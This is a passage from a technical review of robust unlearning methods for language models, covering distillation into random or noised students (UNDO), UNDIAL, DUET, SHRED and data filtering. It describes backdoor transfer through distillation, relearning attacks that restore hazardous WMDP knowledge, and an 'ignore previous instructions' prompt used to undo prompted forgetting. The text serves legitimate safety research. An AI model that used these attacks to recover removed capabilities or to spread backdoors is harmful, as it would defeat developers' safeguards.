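None of these experiments distilled an unlearned teacher into a noised copy of itself, as UNDO does, so the consequences for UNDO are an inference. When α is below 1, the student shares part of the teacher's weights, which is roughly the condition the gradient argument assumes. Training the student to match the teacher on ordinary English could pull it back toward the teacher's weights, including those that still encode Korean after unlearning. This could happen even if the teacher's outputs on Korean were perfectly uniform. The pull should weaken as α rises.

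The gradient argument predicts that the student will come to behave like its teacher, and this teacher behaves as if it knew no Korean. The theory does not imply that the student must also inherit the teacher's hidden machinery. A developer who keeps some of the original weights should therefore treat that inheritance as a risk to test for.

### Benchmark answers, backdoors and memorized text

What leaks also depends on the kind of knowledge and on how the developer distils. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teachers two kinds of hidden knowledge and compared what their students inherited.

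The first kind was familiarity with a benchmark. They fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, then distilled them on unrelated material. Students that trained only on number sequences from these teachers gained 3.2 points on average on GPQA. But in a control test on one small model, the student gained 3.5 points from a GPQA-trained teacher and 2 points from a teacher with no GPQA training, a difference of three questions out of 198. The result is firmer on ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, where the same small student scored almost 9 points higher after learning from a benchmark-trained teacher than from one without that training. Most of these results come from single training runs.

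The second kind was a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the teacher refuse any request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teacher's written text inherited essentially none of it, refusing 1.7% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% for the untouched models. Students trained on its probabilities refused many more, up to 85.5% in the worst case, where the trigger was made up of common words that also appeared in the distillation text.

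The pattern was reversed for memorized passages. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages, then distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion on the same passages. The teacher could recite 1,955 passages that an ordinarily trained model of the student's size could not. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities inherited 18 of them, while one trained on text the teacher had written inherited 50, perhaps because that text included passages the teacher had recited.

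These results can be reconciled by looking at where each kind of knowledge shows up. A conditional rule rarely appears in sampled text but leaves traces throughout the teacher's probabilities. A memorized passage appears word for word in sampled text, but a small student trained to match the probabilities can't reproduce the teacher's confidence and learns a vaguer version. Capability removal is closer to the first case, so matching probabilities is riskier than training on sampled text, though it also gives the student more information about everything the developer wants to keep.

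### Checks to run before paying for distillation

Distillation can take a large fraction of the compute used for the original training run, so it makes sense to use a little compute on the teacher first. The check that takes the least compute is to compare the forget loss with the loss of a uniform guess (the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size), rather than with the loss before unlearning. If the forget loss is well below the uniform level, the teacher still predicts forget text better than a uniform guess would. If it is well above, the developer should compare the probability of the correct token with those of other equally common tokens. If the correct token consistently has the lowest probability, the teacher's outputs still reveal which token is correct.

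An average can hide a few badly leaking passages, so the developer should also look at the worst tokens. Direct questions need checking too, because a teacher that gives a wrong or garbled answer may still rank the right one highly. *Can Native Safety Travel?* describes a suitable test for the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. The tester shows the question without its four options, then scores each option by the probability the model gives it, adjusted for length. A teacher with nothing left to leak should pick the right option about a quarter of the time. The tester should repeat this with rephrased questions, and should also measure the probability of the forbidden word after harmless openings like the one about the data center.

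Exact string matching is a poor way to detect leaks. Mansurov and colleagues first counted a student as compromised only if it repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word. Every student scored 0% on this measure, even one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests in different words. A second language model, used as a judge, caught the paraphrases and agreed with human readers on 98% of a sample of 50.

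If the forget set includes passages that the student must not recite, the developer can predict in advance most of the ones it would memorize. Borkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how predictable a passage is to the teacher and how well a standard compression program shrinks it. The classifier identified every passage that the student later memorized, with a false alarm rate of roughly 0.2%. Across a million passages, that would mean about 2,000 false alarms for some 700 real cases, which is acceptable when the remedy is to drop the passage. Removing the memorized passages before distillation cut the number the student could recite from 706 to 4.

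The most informative check is a small rehearsal. The developer takes a small model that never had the capability, distils the teacher into it on a sample of the planned text, and runs a relearning attack on the model before and after. A second copy, distilled from a teacher that never had the capability, serves as a control, since extra training alone may change how fast a model learns. If the first copy relearns faster than the control, the teacher's outputs are still passing on some of the capability. The sample may not need to be large. In one test by Tang and colleagues, which passed a simple preference between small models, a few hundred texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. A broad skill could need far more text before any transfer is detectable, so a rehearsal that finds no difference is weaker evidence that the teacher is safe than a faster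 relearning result is that it isn't.

A developer who plans to keep some of the teacher's weights also needs to examine the teacher's internal representations. *RULER* (2026) reports that models unlearned by five different methods could pass tests of their outputs while their internal representations of the forgotten records still differed measurably from what real forgetting would leave. These traces affect a fully random student only if they reach the teacher's outputs, but a noised copy of the teacher starts with them.

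## Distilling into a freshly initialized student

Unlearn-and-Distill is the most thorough way to discard the original weights, because the developer throws away the teacher once the new student has copied it. In the oracle experiment, a randomly initialized student that copied the oracle relearned slowly. Lee and colleagues then tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher.

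### The procedure

The method needs the reference model and the text from its pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

1. Unlearn the reference model with a method such as MaxEnt. The result is the teacher.
2. Build a student with the same architecture (the same number and arrangement of weights) and fill it with random numbers.
3. Run the teacher over the pretraining text, including the text from the forget domain, to get its next-token probabilities at every position.
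4. Train the student to match those probabilities with the forward KL loss, for as many update steps as pretraining took.

For the Korean test, this meant one pass through the English and Korean text at a peak learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁴, more than double the rate used in pretraining. The arithmetic student trained for 1,000 steps, as its reference model had. Using a student of the same size means that size can't explain any difference in relearning speed. Companies that distil usually want a smaller student. Lee and colleagues suggest that these companies add an unlearning step before their existing distillation, but every student in the paper's tests was as large as its teacher.

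### Why a small labelled set is enough

Only step 1 needs labelled examples of what to forget and what to keep. During distillation, the MaxEnt teacher gives nearly uniform probabilities on Korean and ordinary predictions on English, and the student learns both responses from unlabelled text. Training an oracle, by contrast, requires a decision about every document in the pretraining data.

Lee and colleagues put the labelled share at less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. GradDiff and MaxEnt each ran for 100 steps with four documents per batch, or about 400 Korean documents. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per document, that is at most about 0.04% of the two billion pretraining tokens. Choosing a learning rate also took 500,000 tokens of labelled test text in each language.

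Four hundred documents were enough because Korean pages look much alike. The team had more trouble with WMDP, the test of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Its standard forget and retain texts differ in many ways besides their subject. The team suspected that unlearning methods were picking up on those other differences and so failing to generalize to the test questions. It had a language model turn both sets into questions and answers, which left the subject as the main difference. A developer who labels very little data therefore needs harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones.

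### How the students relearned

The team made six students, one for each combination of the three unlearning methods and the two test setups. It ran the same 500-step relearning attack as before on each student, its teacher and the matching oracle. For arithmetic, the attacker's two million tokens mixed one part multiplication and division problems with three parts English.

All six students relearned more slowly than their teachers, both at the attacker's best learning rate and on average over all the rates tried. Lee and colleagues report that in some cases the student's curve was close to the oracle's. The arithmetic RMU student described earlier was the weakest.

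The paper presents these results as curves, without robustness scores, so "close to the oracle" is a judgement from the plots. The phrase describes relearning speed, and a determined attacker can still teach either the student or the oracle to multiply.

### The explanation, and what would count against it

Lee and colleagues argue that distillation transfers a teacher's behavior but not its latent capabilities, because a capability that never affects the teacher's outputs gives the student nothing to copy.

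In the two-weight model from earlier, with output a·b·x, the suppressed teacher has a = 0 and b = 10, so its output is always 0. Suppose a fresh student starts with a = 0.1 and b = 0.1. Training it to output 0 shrinks both weights slightly, and nothing in the teacher's output pushes b toward 10. The student ends up close to the version that relearned almost nothing in one step. A real student is a less extreme case, because it also learns English, and some of what it learns will help with Korean. The same is true of the oracle, so the oracle is the right comparison.

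The explanation would be doubtful if a student whose teacher's outputs revealed nothing in any context still relearned the unlearned material faster than a student distilled from an oracle.

The tree-story student described earlier relearned quickly, but its teacher probably leaked information through ordinary sentences. That failure doesn't contradict the explanation, but it shows how hard its condition is to meet. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) shows how much a student can reconstruct from partial evidence. A small network was trained to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping the remainder after division by 113). It memorized 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums without learning the general rule. Students then trained on the network's probabilities for some of the memorized sums. With enough of them, the students answered the remaining memorized sums perfectly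 without having trained on them. On sums outside the memorized set, they did as badly as their teacher.

This result depended heavily on *temperature*, a number τ that divides the model's raw scores (logits) before they become probabilities. A high temperature flattens the distribution and makes small differences between unlikely answers count for more. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 at τ = 1 become roughly 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26 at τ = 10. The students recovered the hidden sums at τ = 10, but at τ = 0.1 their performance no longer depended on the teacher. Lee's team used τ = 1, and one member suggested that another value might speed up distillation. A developer who raises the temperature should repeat the leakage checks at the new setting.

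Behrens and Zdeborová's teacher had not unlearned anything and would answer the hidden sums if asked. Their students succeeded by recovering the teacher's whole input-output function from part of it. If a teacher instead responds to all Korean with uniform guesses, a student that recovers its whole function will do the same. The risk comes from inputs where unlearning failed, because a student may reconstruct the teacher's behaviour on them even if the distillation text never covers them.

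Teachers that score about the same on a direct test can also pass on different amounts of a trait. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on documents that stated it. The teachers were about equally biased whether the statement came at the start or the end of each document, but students picked up substantially less of the preference when the statement came at the start. Those students were already pretrained, so the size of the effect in a fresh student is unknown.

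Two other explanations for slow relearning need ruling out. The student might be damaged in general, which would show in its retain performance. Or training on a billion tokens of Korean with near-uniform targets might itself make Korean harder to learn. This second explanation can't fully explain the robustness, because a student distilled without any Korean text was also robust in the team's preliminary test.

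### Is this data filtering by another route?

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote a 2024 paper on whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights, questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill is a new kind of method. He suspected that a model unlearned with RMU roughly outputs noise when the text looks harmful and otherwise predicts as before. If so, the teacher contains a hidden classifier for harmful text, and distilling from it is a way to filter data.

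Roger proposed doing the same thing explicitly, with a classifier. The developer labels a small set of examples, trains the classifier on them and runs it over the pretraining text. The student skips the tokens the classifier flags or gets noise as their target. On all other tokens, it copies the original model, which has not been unlearned. On this view, the main advantage of an unlearned teacher is that one model both detects the tokens to withhold and provides the targets for the rest. Roger thought that attaching a small classifier to the original model would probably save as much computing.

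Lee's team replied that unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering the whole dataset. Roger answered that his classifier also learns from a small labelled set. He is right, because although a filter must classify every document, people don't have to label them all.

The team's second reply was that unlearning lets a developer find problems earlier. Harmful abilities can come from combinations of harmless-looking text, and a developer who filters the data learns what the model can do only after training it. With unlearning, the developer can adjust the teacher until it behaves well and only then distill it. Roger doubted that good behaviour proves much, because unlearning is shallow and a teacher that refuses to help with a weapon may still predict the relevant pretraining text accurately. The developer would have to check its predictions on that text too, and checking a classifier on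 the same text would be about as informative. This weakens the team's argument considerably, although testing a model's behaviour can still expose a gap that the labels missed.

Leakage through harmless text is the hardest point to settle. Addie Foote, one of the paper's authors, raised the data center example to distinguish a classifier, which only screens text, from unlearning, which changes the teacher's probabilities. She thought the closer parallel to Unlearn-and-Distill was filtering followed by ordinary pretraining, where the student learns from text and has no teacher to leak anything.

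Roger accepted that the leak could happen but doubted that unlearning would stop it. He argued that if an RMU teacher's predictions on harmless text are almost identical to the original model's, the teacher will leak on that text just as the original would. He was about 60% confident. Foote expected the differences on harmless text to be small but important. She said the team had not tested this.

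The learning-rate sweeps are only weak evidence. Even the mildest RMU setting on Korean noticeably damaged the teacher's English, so that teacher was clearly not predicting as before. But it was also a poor teacher, and Roger's claim is more plausible for a well-tuned one. MaxEnt barely changed the average English loss, but an average can't show whether the loss changed on the few tokens that matter.

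Neither side had run the direct comparison, which would start from one reference model and one small labelled set and produce three students. The first would be distilled from an unlearned teacher, the second would be distilled from the original model on text screened by a classifier, and the third would train on the screened text without a teacher. A relearning attack on all three would show whether unlearning adds anything beyond classification, and the teachers' probabilities on harmless text would help explain the result. Arithmetic would be a better setting than Korean because its forbidden and permitted problems share so much wording.

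Until someone runs it, Roger's account seems about right for subjects that are easy to recognize, such as Korean, where filtering before distillation worked in the team's preliminary test. Foote's argument should matter most where harmful and harmless text overlap. The team described only one such case, the tree stories, and an unlearned teacher did not produce a robust student there either.

### Later evidence from filtering

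Later research has made filtering look stronger but hasn't tested it against distillation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtered models with models unlearned by RMU, using medicine as the forget domain. The attacker fine-tuned each model on medical text until it matched an unfiltered baseline. For models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing token filtering took 3 times as many when training ignored the loss on flagged tokens, and 13 times as many when it removed them. The gap between filtering and RMU widened as models grew.

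The gain from whole-document filtering is surprisingly small. Lee and colleagues' oracle is a perfect filter, so matching it would be a better result than matching the filter a company could build today. An unlearned teacher can respond differently to each token, which might put its student nearer the stronger end of this range. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't distil the RMU models into fresh weights.

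Roger also suggested that the noise itself might be useful. If training a student to predict badly on harmful text makes it robust, developers could do that during pretraining and skip the teacher. The model would train to raise its loss on flagged tokens, as in GradDiff, instead of ignoring them. A member of Lee's team recalled that this harms general ability but did not have a reference. However, *DETER* (2026) reports only limited damage to retained abilities when suppression during pretraining is added to document filtering. At every model size, the combination more than doubled the paper's measure of resistance to adversarial fine-tuning, compared with filtering alone or RMU.

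Unlearn-and-Distill does something similar, since its student trains on near-uniform targets for Korean. *DETER*'s result suggests that such a student might even beat an oracle that never saw any Korean, but Lee and colleagues' small students at best came close to the oracle.

### Distillation that keeps the original weights

Several unlearning methods also use distillation but start the student with the original model's weights. The word "robust" in their descriptions can refer to quite different tests.

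| Method | Teacher | Student starts from | What the robustness test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn-and-Distill | Model unlearned by fine-tuning | Random weights | Relearning by fine-tuning |
| UNDIAL | Original model with adjusted scores | Original weights | Stability of the unlearning process |
| DUET | Original model with a prompt | Original weights | A prompt that reverses the instruction |
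| SHRED | Original model with adjusted scores | Original weights | Relearning by fine-tuning on a few examples |

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the true next token at every position in a passage the model should forget, then converts the logits into probabilities and trains the model to match them. Suppose the model gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the memorized word is "mat". With γ = 3, the targets become about 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, so the model learns to rank "sofa" first.

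UNDIAL's targets stay fixed throughout training, so it settles into a stable state, unlike gradient ascent. Dong and colleagues use "robust" to mean that the method tolerates long training, larger forget sets and different settings. Lee and colleagues tested UNDIAL against relearning attacks, and their own method, UNDO, kept the forgotten skill down better at each attack strength they tried.

*DUET* creates its teacher by instructing the original model to act as if it had never known about a subject, such as the Harry Potter books. The same model without the instruction then learns to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits. The training data consists of only 100 questions about the books and a similar number on other subjects, about 2,200 tokens in all.

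To test whether the forgetting could be undone, the experimenters added a prompt telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, then scored its answers to 500 questions by their overlap with the correct ones. The prompted teacher's score rose from 4.52 to 37.62, close to the original model's 39.99. The trained student's score rose only from 5.98 to 7.27, as one would expect, because its forgetting is in the weights and it has no instruction to ignore. This test doesn't cover an attacker who fine-tunes the weights, and the oracle-matching experiment suggests that a student built on the original weights would be vulnerable to such an attack.

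*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) refines UNDIAL by changing the training targets at only some positions in a memorized passage. The tokens with the lowest probabilities tend to be names, dates and other specifics, while the rest are mostly ordinary grammar. SHRED removes the memorized token from the targets at the least predictable half of the positions and keeps the original predictions elsewhere. The unchanged targets preserve the model's general ability, so the method needs no retain set. Changing the targets at every position, which is essentially UNDIAL, gave a worse balance between forgetting and general ability.

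Hu and colleagues tested SHRED against a relearning attack on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 forgotten examples. The average probability of a correct answer rose by 0.15 for SHRED, compared with 0.05 for a model retrained without the facts, 0.47 for NPO, a common method that trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and 0.67 for RMU.

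This is the best evidence here that a student can keep its original weights and still resist relearning fairly well, but its probability rose three times as much as the retrained model's. The attack was also much lighter than the one on the Korean models, and the target was a short list of invented facts the model had only recently learned. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to removing a whole field such as cybersecurity, because it can't demote a concept that never appears in the forget set.

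## Distilling into a noised copy of the unlearned model

Unlearn-and-Distill discards all of the teacher's weights, while SHRED and similar methods start from all of them. UNDO falls between the two, with a student that starts as a damaged copy of the teacher. The developer chooses how much to damage the copy before repairing it. Lee and colleagues designed UNDO for developers who would accept somewhat less robustness in exchange for a shorter repair.

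### Unlearn, noise, distill

1. Unlearn the reference model by ordinary fine-tuning. The result is the teacher. Lee and colleagues reused their MaxEnt teachers for Korean and arithmetic.
2. Copy the teacher, shrink every weight in the copy towards zero and add a little random noise. The result is the student.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, using the forward KL loss and the same unlabelled pretraining text as before, until it performs nearly as well as the teacher on the retain set.

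The noising step applies one formula to each weight:

student weight = (1 − α) × teacher weight + α × β × N

Here α is the mixing coefficient, β is the noise scale and N is a random number from Xavier initialization, a standard method for setting a new network's starting weights. Xavier initialization draws each entry of a weight matrix uniformly between −√(6/(m + n)) and +√(6/(m + n)), where m and n are the matrix's dimensions. Bias vectors, the constants that some layers add to their outputs, get no noise, but the formula still shrinks them.

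Take a teacher weight of 0.40 and a random draw N = −0.20, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The student's weight is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.160 − 0.012 = 0.148. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking. With α = β = 1, the teacher's weight drops out and the student's is −0.20, a fresh random weight, so Unlearn-and-Distill is UNDO at its most extreme setting. (The draw is unrealistically large, to keep the arithmetic simple. For a 320-by-1,280 matrix in the Korean model, N never exceeds about 0.06 in size.)

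Repair stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's retain performance or finishes one pass through the pretraining text, whichever comes first. The arithmetic teacher solved 79.5% of addition and subtraction problems, so its student can stop at about 75.5%. Language performance is measured by loss. If the rule means a loss within 5% of the teacher's 4.99, the student can stop at about 5.24, where it typically gives the correct English token a probability 22% lower than the teacher does. That is several times the damage that unlearning did to the model's English. A developer shipping a product would probably want a stricter threshold, which means a longer repair.

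The student must have the same shape as the teacher because it starts as a noised copy of it. A member of Lee's team suggested that developers who want a smaller model could start from a noised copy of an existing small model, but the paper doesn't test this.

### A trick designed to preserve what a network knows

The noising step comes from *shrink-and-perturb*, which Ash and Adams (2019) developed in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* for a different purpose, retraining a model as new data arrive. Continuing from the old weights saves time, but it produced worse models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an image classifier that started from a model trained on half the data reached 74.4% accuracy, while one trained on all the data from a random start reached 78.0%.

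Ash and Adams closed this gap by multiplying the old weights by a factor λ below 1 and adding a scaled-down random network. If λ is 1 − α and the random network's scale is αβ, this is UNDO's formula. In a test where data arrived in batches of 1,000 images, λ = 0.6 with a noise scale of 0.01 matched the accuracy of training from scratch and trained much faster.

The trick works partly because shrinking a network's weights leaves its answers largely intact. Ash and Adams prove this for ReLU networks without biases or normalization. Multiplying every weight in such a network by λ multiplies its logits by λ^L, where L is the number of layers, so the most likely answer stays the same. With three layers and λ = 0.4, the factor is 0.064, which is equivalent to dividing the logits by a temperature of about 16. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, which are much closer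 together but in the same order.

More complicated networks roughly follow the same pattern. In Ash and Adams's tests, a small network with biases lost accuracy only when λ fell below 0.6. Another network, with batch normalization (which rescales signals between layers), lost accuracy only under extreme shrinking. Language models are built differently, so the proof doesn't cover them and these thresholds don't carry over. But the tests do show that a network's weights can shrink a lot without the network losing much of what it learned.

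When β = 0, the noising step destroys no information, because dividing every weight by 1 − α recovers the teacher exactly. An attacker can't do this, since the developer releases only the repaired student. But any lasting forgetting still has to come from the repair, which must rebuild the student's English without rebuilding its Korean the way it was before.

### How far away the student starts

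The formula also gives the distance between student and teacher before repair. Subtracting the teacher's weight from both sides leaves

student weight − teacher weight = α × (β × N − teacher weight)

Now treat all the teacher's weights as one long vector θ, with length ‖θ‖, and all the random draws as another vector N. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to θ, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

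distance ≈ α × √(‖θ‖² + β² × ‖N‖²)

If the two vectors are equally long and β = 0.1, the noise adds only 0.5% to the distance. If the noise vector were three times as long, it would add about 4%. So for small β, the student's distance from the teacher starts at about α times the teacher's weight norm, mostly because its weights were shrunk.

Shrinking moves the weights straight towards zero and keeps their direction. Only the noise turns them, by an angle whose tangent is αβ‖N‖ / ((1 − α)‖θ‖). The table gives both quantities for a few settings, assuming that ‖N‖ = ‖θ‖:

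| α | β | Distance from teacher, as a share of its norm | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1° |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9° |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 13° |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.99 | 67° |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 90° |

A distance of 0.60 sounds like a lot of damage, but at that setting the student still points almost exactly where the teacher did.

The two-weight model from earlier shows how shrinking the weights might help anyway. The suppressed teacher has a = 0 and b = 10, and one relearning step restores its output from 0 to the correct value of 1. With α = 0.6 and the noise left out, the student has a = 0 and b = 4, and the same step raises a to 0.04 and the output to 0.16. At α = 0.8, the output reaches only 0.04. Shrinking b by a factor of 1 − α multiplies the output gained in the first relearning step by (1 − α)².

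In the toy model, repair leaves b at 4 because the student's output already matches the teacher's. In a real network, the weights that support Korean also support English to some degree, so restoring English could make those weights grow back. The teacher's own weights also reproduce its outputs exactly, so the distillation loss does not penalize the student for returning to them.

Lee and colleagues don't report the distance between teacher and student after repair, so the table gives only the distance before it. Their relearning tests provide indirect evidence that heavily damaged students don't fully return to the teacher's weights, because these students relearn more slowly than the teacher. In a loosely similar experiment, Ash and Adams continued training networks from old weights without shrinking them. The networks that performed well on new images had final weights that correlated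 little with their starting weights, and they took about as long to train as networks trained from scratch. This suggests that training can move a network away from its old weights but may need many steps to do so.

It would be useful to know how far the student's weights are from the teacher's after repair. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui et al. (2025) report that two measures predict how well an unlearned image classifier resists relearning. One is its distance from the original model, and the other is linear mode connectivity, or whether performance holds up along the straight line between the two sets of weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* finds a much weaker link between distance and resistance in language models. Across 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models, the rank correlation between distance and the amount of knowledge recovered in an attack was −0.36, where −1 would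 be a perfect prediction. For UNDO, the angle between the repaired student and the teacher may be more informative than the distance, since a small angle would suggest that the old structure had returned. Either measurement takes almost no computation once a developer has both models.

### What the α and β sweeps found

Lee and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β fixed at 0.1, and ran each setting with five random seeds. Robustness rose with α in both setups. For Korean, the increase was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning. For arithmetic, the gains were meaningful only at about α = 0.55 and above. At the highest values of α, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data.

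The paper doesn't explain why arithmetic needs so much more damage. Plausibly, the two skills overlap so much that repairing addition rebuilds some of what multiplication uses. At a given α, the arithmetic student also regained its teacher's performance after a smaller share of the pretraining text, so its weights had less time to move away from the old ones. But the two setups also differ in model size, training length and other settings, and two setups are too few to show which difference matters. A value of α that worked for one capability may not work for another.

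In a second sweep, on Korean only, the team combined four values of α (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) with four of β (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1). The mixing coefficient α again had a larger effect than the noise scale β on both robustness and the number of distillation steps. The noise scale mattered mainly at α = 0.1, where adding noise could improve robustness. At higher α, values of β below 1 usually worked at least as well as β = 1. In a later trial on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights, the team left out the noise.

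β may matter so little because the student keeps the same remnant of the teacher, (1 − α) × θ, whatever β is. β only sets how much noise is added. At α = 0.7, raising β from 0.1 to 1 moves the student's starting weights from about 13° to about 67° away from the teacher's, but this brought no consistent gain. This fits the idea that relearning speed depends on how much of the teacher survives rather than on how much noise covers it. At α = 0.1, the remnant is the teacher's weights scaled by 0.9, so extra noise may be the only thing that disturbs them.

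A more damaged student also trains for longer before it reaches 95%, and the longer training might account for some of the robustness. It can't account for all of it, since the matched reference model in the oracle experiment had a full pass of distillation with no damage and still relearned quickly. Giving students with different α the same number of steps would separate the two effects. The stopping rule prevents this, but it makes the students comparable in retain performance.

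The sweeps suggest fixing β at about 0.1 and tuning α. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 when they compared UNDO with other methods. No value of α guarantees forgetting. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee describes sufficient damage as necessary but not enough for robust unlearning, so each student still has to be tested with a relearning attack.

### One dose of noise or several

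A developer could also noise the student lightly, repair it, and repeat. Lee's team tried a few such schedules and found that adding all the noise at once made distillation faster for the same total noise and robustness. Their trials were limited, and they didn't rule out a better schedule.

Without repair between doses, their effects compound, so three doses with α of about 0.26 shrink the weights as much as one dose of 0.6 (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.4). With repair, the weights may grow back after each dose, which makes the total dose a poor way to compare schedules.

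Repeated noising seems compatible with keeping a model capable. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 15,000 image classifiers and applied shrink-and-perturb up to 25 times in a run without increasing total training. They used λ = 0.4 and a noise scale of 0.1, which correspond to α = 0.6 and β of about 0.17 in UNDO. Accuracy fell suddenly after each application, then quickly recovered. In a bare training setup on CIFAR-10, the method raised final accuracy from 83.8% to 88.8%. With data augmentation and other well-tuned techniques, it made no real difference (94.7% against 95.0%).

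In some of these runs, the network also distilled from a copy of itself saved at the end of the previous stage, while continuing to train on the correct labels. This resembles repeated UNDO, but without an unlearned teacher. Zaidi and colleagues wanted better accuracy and did not test forgetting. For UNDO, the quick recovery could be a bad sign as well as a good one, because a network that regains its abilities so fast may be rebuilding them from what remains of its old weights.

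*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) mixes fresh random weights into image models at every unlearning step and uses no teacher. Ash and Adams point out that shrinking and perturbing weights at every step behaves much like strong weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero, with added noise. UNDO instead damages the weights once, then repairs the model without adding more noise.

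### Noise everywhere or only where the skill is

UNDO damages every weight equally, including those that have nothing to do with Korean, and the repair has to restore them all. Damaging mainly the weights that matter for the forget set could make the repair much shorter. Fabien Roger guessed that better-targeted noise could give near-perfect robustness using about 1% of pretraining compute. A member of Lee's team agreed that the idea was promising but expected it to work better for single facts than for broad skills.

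*Distance Is Not Enough* has the closest evidence. Its method, Forget-Retain Pruning, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the ratio of the activity that reaches it on forget text to the activity that reaches it on retain text. Weights with higher scores matter more for the forget set. The method sets the highest-scoring weights in each row of a matrix to zero. In UNDO's terms, this is α = 1 and β = 0 for those weights and α = 0 for the others.

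On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, this pruning cut accuracy on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP from 58.3% to 42.9%. After an attack that fine-tuned the model on retain data, accuracy was 41.7%, while the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. But pruning also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8%. *Distance Is Not Enough* has no distillation step that might repair this damage, and Lee and colleagues do no targeting, so combining targeting with distillation remains to be tried. The attack was fairly weak against this method. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training text activates its input, so retain text barely changes weights that respond mainly to forget text. An attacker with forget data can change those weights.

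The same paper proposes predicting robustness without an attack, from how closely an update concentrates on forget-critical weights and avoids retain-critical ones. Across the same 30 models, this predictor had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovered knowledge, much stronger than the correlation for distance. However, it ignores the overall size of an update, so it doesn't distinguish between UNDO's noising settings. Pure shrinking gets the same score at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.8, although Lee and colleagues found very different relearning speeds across that range. The predictor is meant for finished models, and a repaired student might score differently. Still, the sweeps show that unselective damage can work if there is enough of it and a teacher guides the repair.

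Unlike global noise, targeted noise leaves the weights behind part of a skill intact if the developer's examples miss that part. Because the damage is local, the repair may then barely change those weights. The saving may justify this risk for a narrow set of facts, but global noise is safer for a dangerous field with unclear boundaries.

### Matching activations instead of outputs

Lee's team also suggested training the student to match the teacher's internal activations during repair. Activations carry far more information per token than output probabilities, so the student might recover sooner.

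But these activations may still reveal the skill. In the two-weight model, the teacher's output is a·b·x, and b·x is its internal activation. A student that has to match both will restore b to 10 and keep a at 0, which recreates the suppressed teacher exactly. One relearning step would then bring the skill back.

Matching activations only on retain text would reduce this danger, except where retain and forget text rely on the same internal computations, as in arithmetic. A teacher unlearned with RMU, which scrambles activations, might be a better candidate, although RMU leaves the earliest layers mostly unchanged. A developer who tries activation matching should therefore also repair a second student from the same noised weights by matching outputs alone, and run the same relearning attack on both.

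## Resetting or noising weights and retraining on retained data

A developer can also do without a teacher by resetting or adding noise to the reference model's weights, then training it normally on retained data. This saves the work of unlearning a teacher and avoids the risk that a teacher's probabilities leak the forgotten skill. But without a teacher to supply uninformative targets, training on unfiltered text would teach the model Korean again, so someone has to label and filter the repair data first.

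These methods lie between fine-tuning, which doesn't damage the weights first, and retraining from scratch. If the developer resets every weight and trains for long enough on perfectly filtered data, the result is the oracle. Stopping short of that saves compute, but the surviving weights may still hold what the developer wanted to remove. Most of the research is on deleting particular records from image classifiers, because these models are small enough to retrain for comparison.

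### Resetting only the last layers

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes two simple baselines. In *EU-k* (exact unlearning of the last k layers), the developer resets the last k layers to random values and retrains them on the retain set with the original training procedure, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. *CF-k* trains the same layers on the same data but skips the reset. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from old examples when training continues without them. CF-k needs far fewer passes through the data because its layers are already trained. Neither method needs the forget set. Increasing k makes both methods forget more but requires more computation.

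The word "exact" applies only to the layers that EU-k resets. The frozen layers learned from the forget set and still produce the same activations for each input. The reset layers then train on those activations.

In the two-weight model from earlier, with output a·b·x, let b be the frozen layer and a the last layer. EU-1 resets a to a new random value and leaves b at 10. An attacker then trains a for one step on the usual example (x = 1, correct output 1, learning rate 0.01). The step moves a to exactly 0.1 whatever value it had before, and the output becomes 1, so resetting a made no difference to the attack. CF-1 has the same weakness because it also leaves b at 10.

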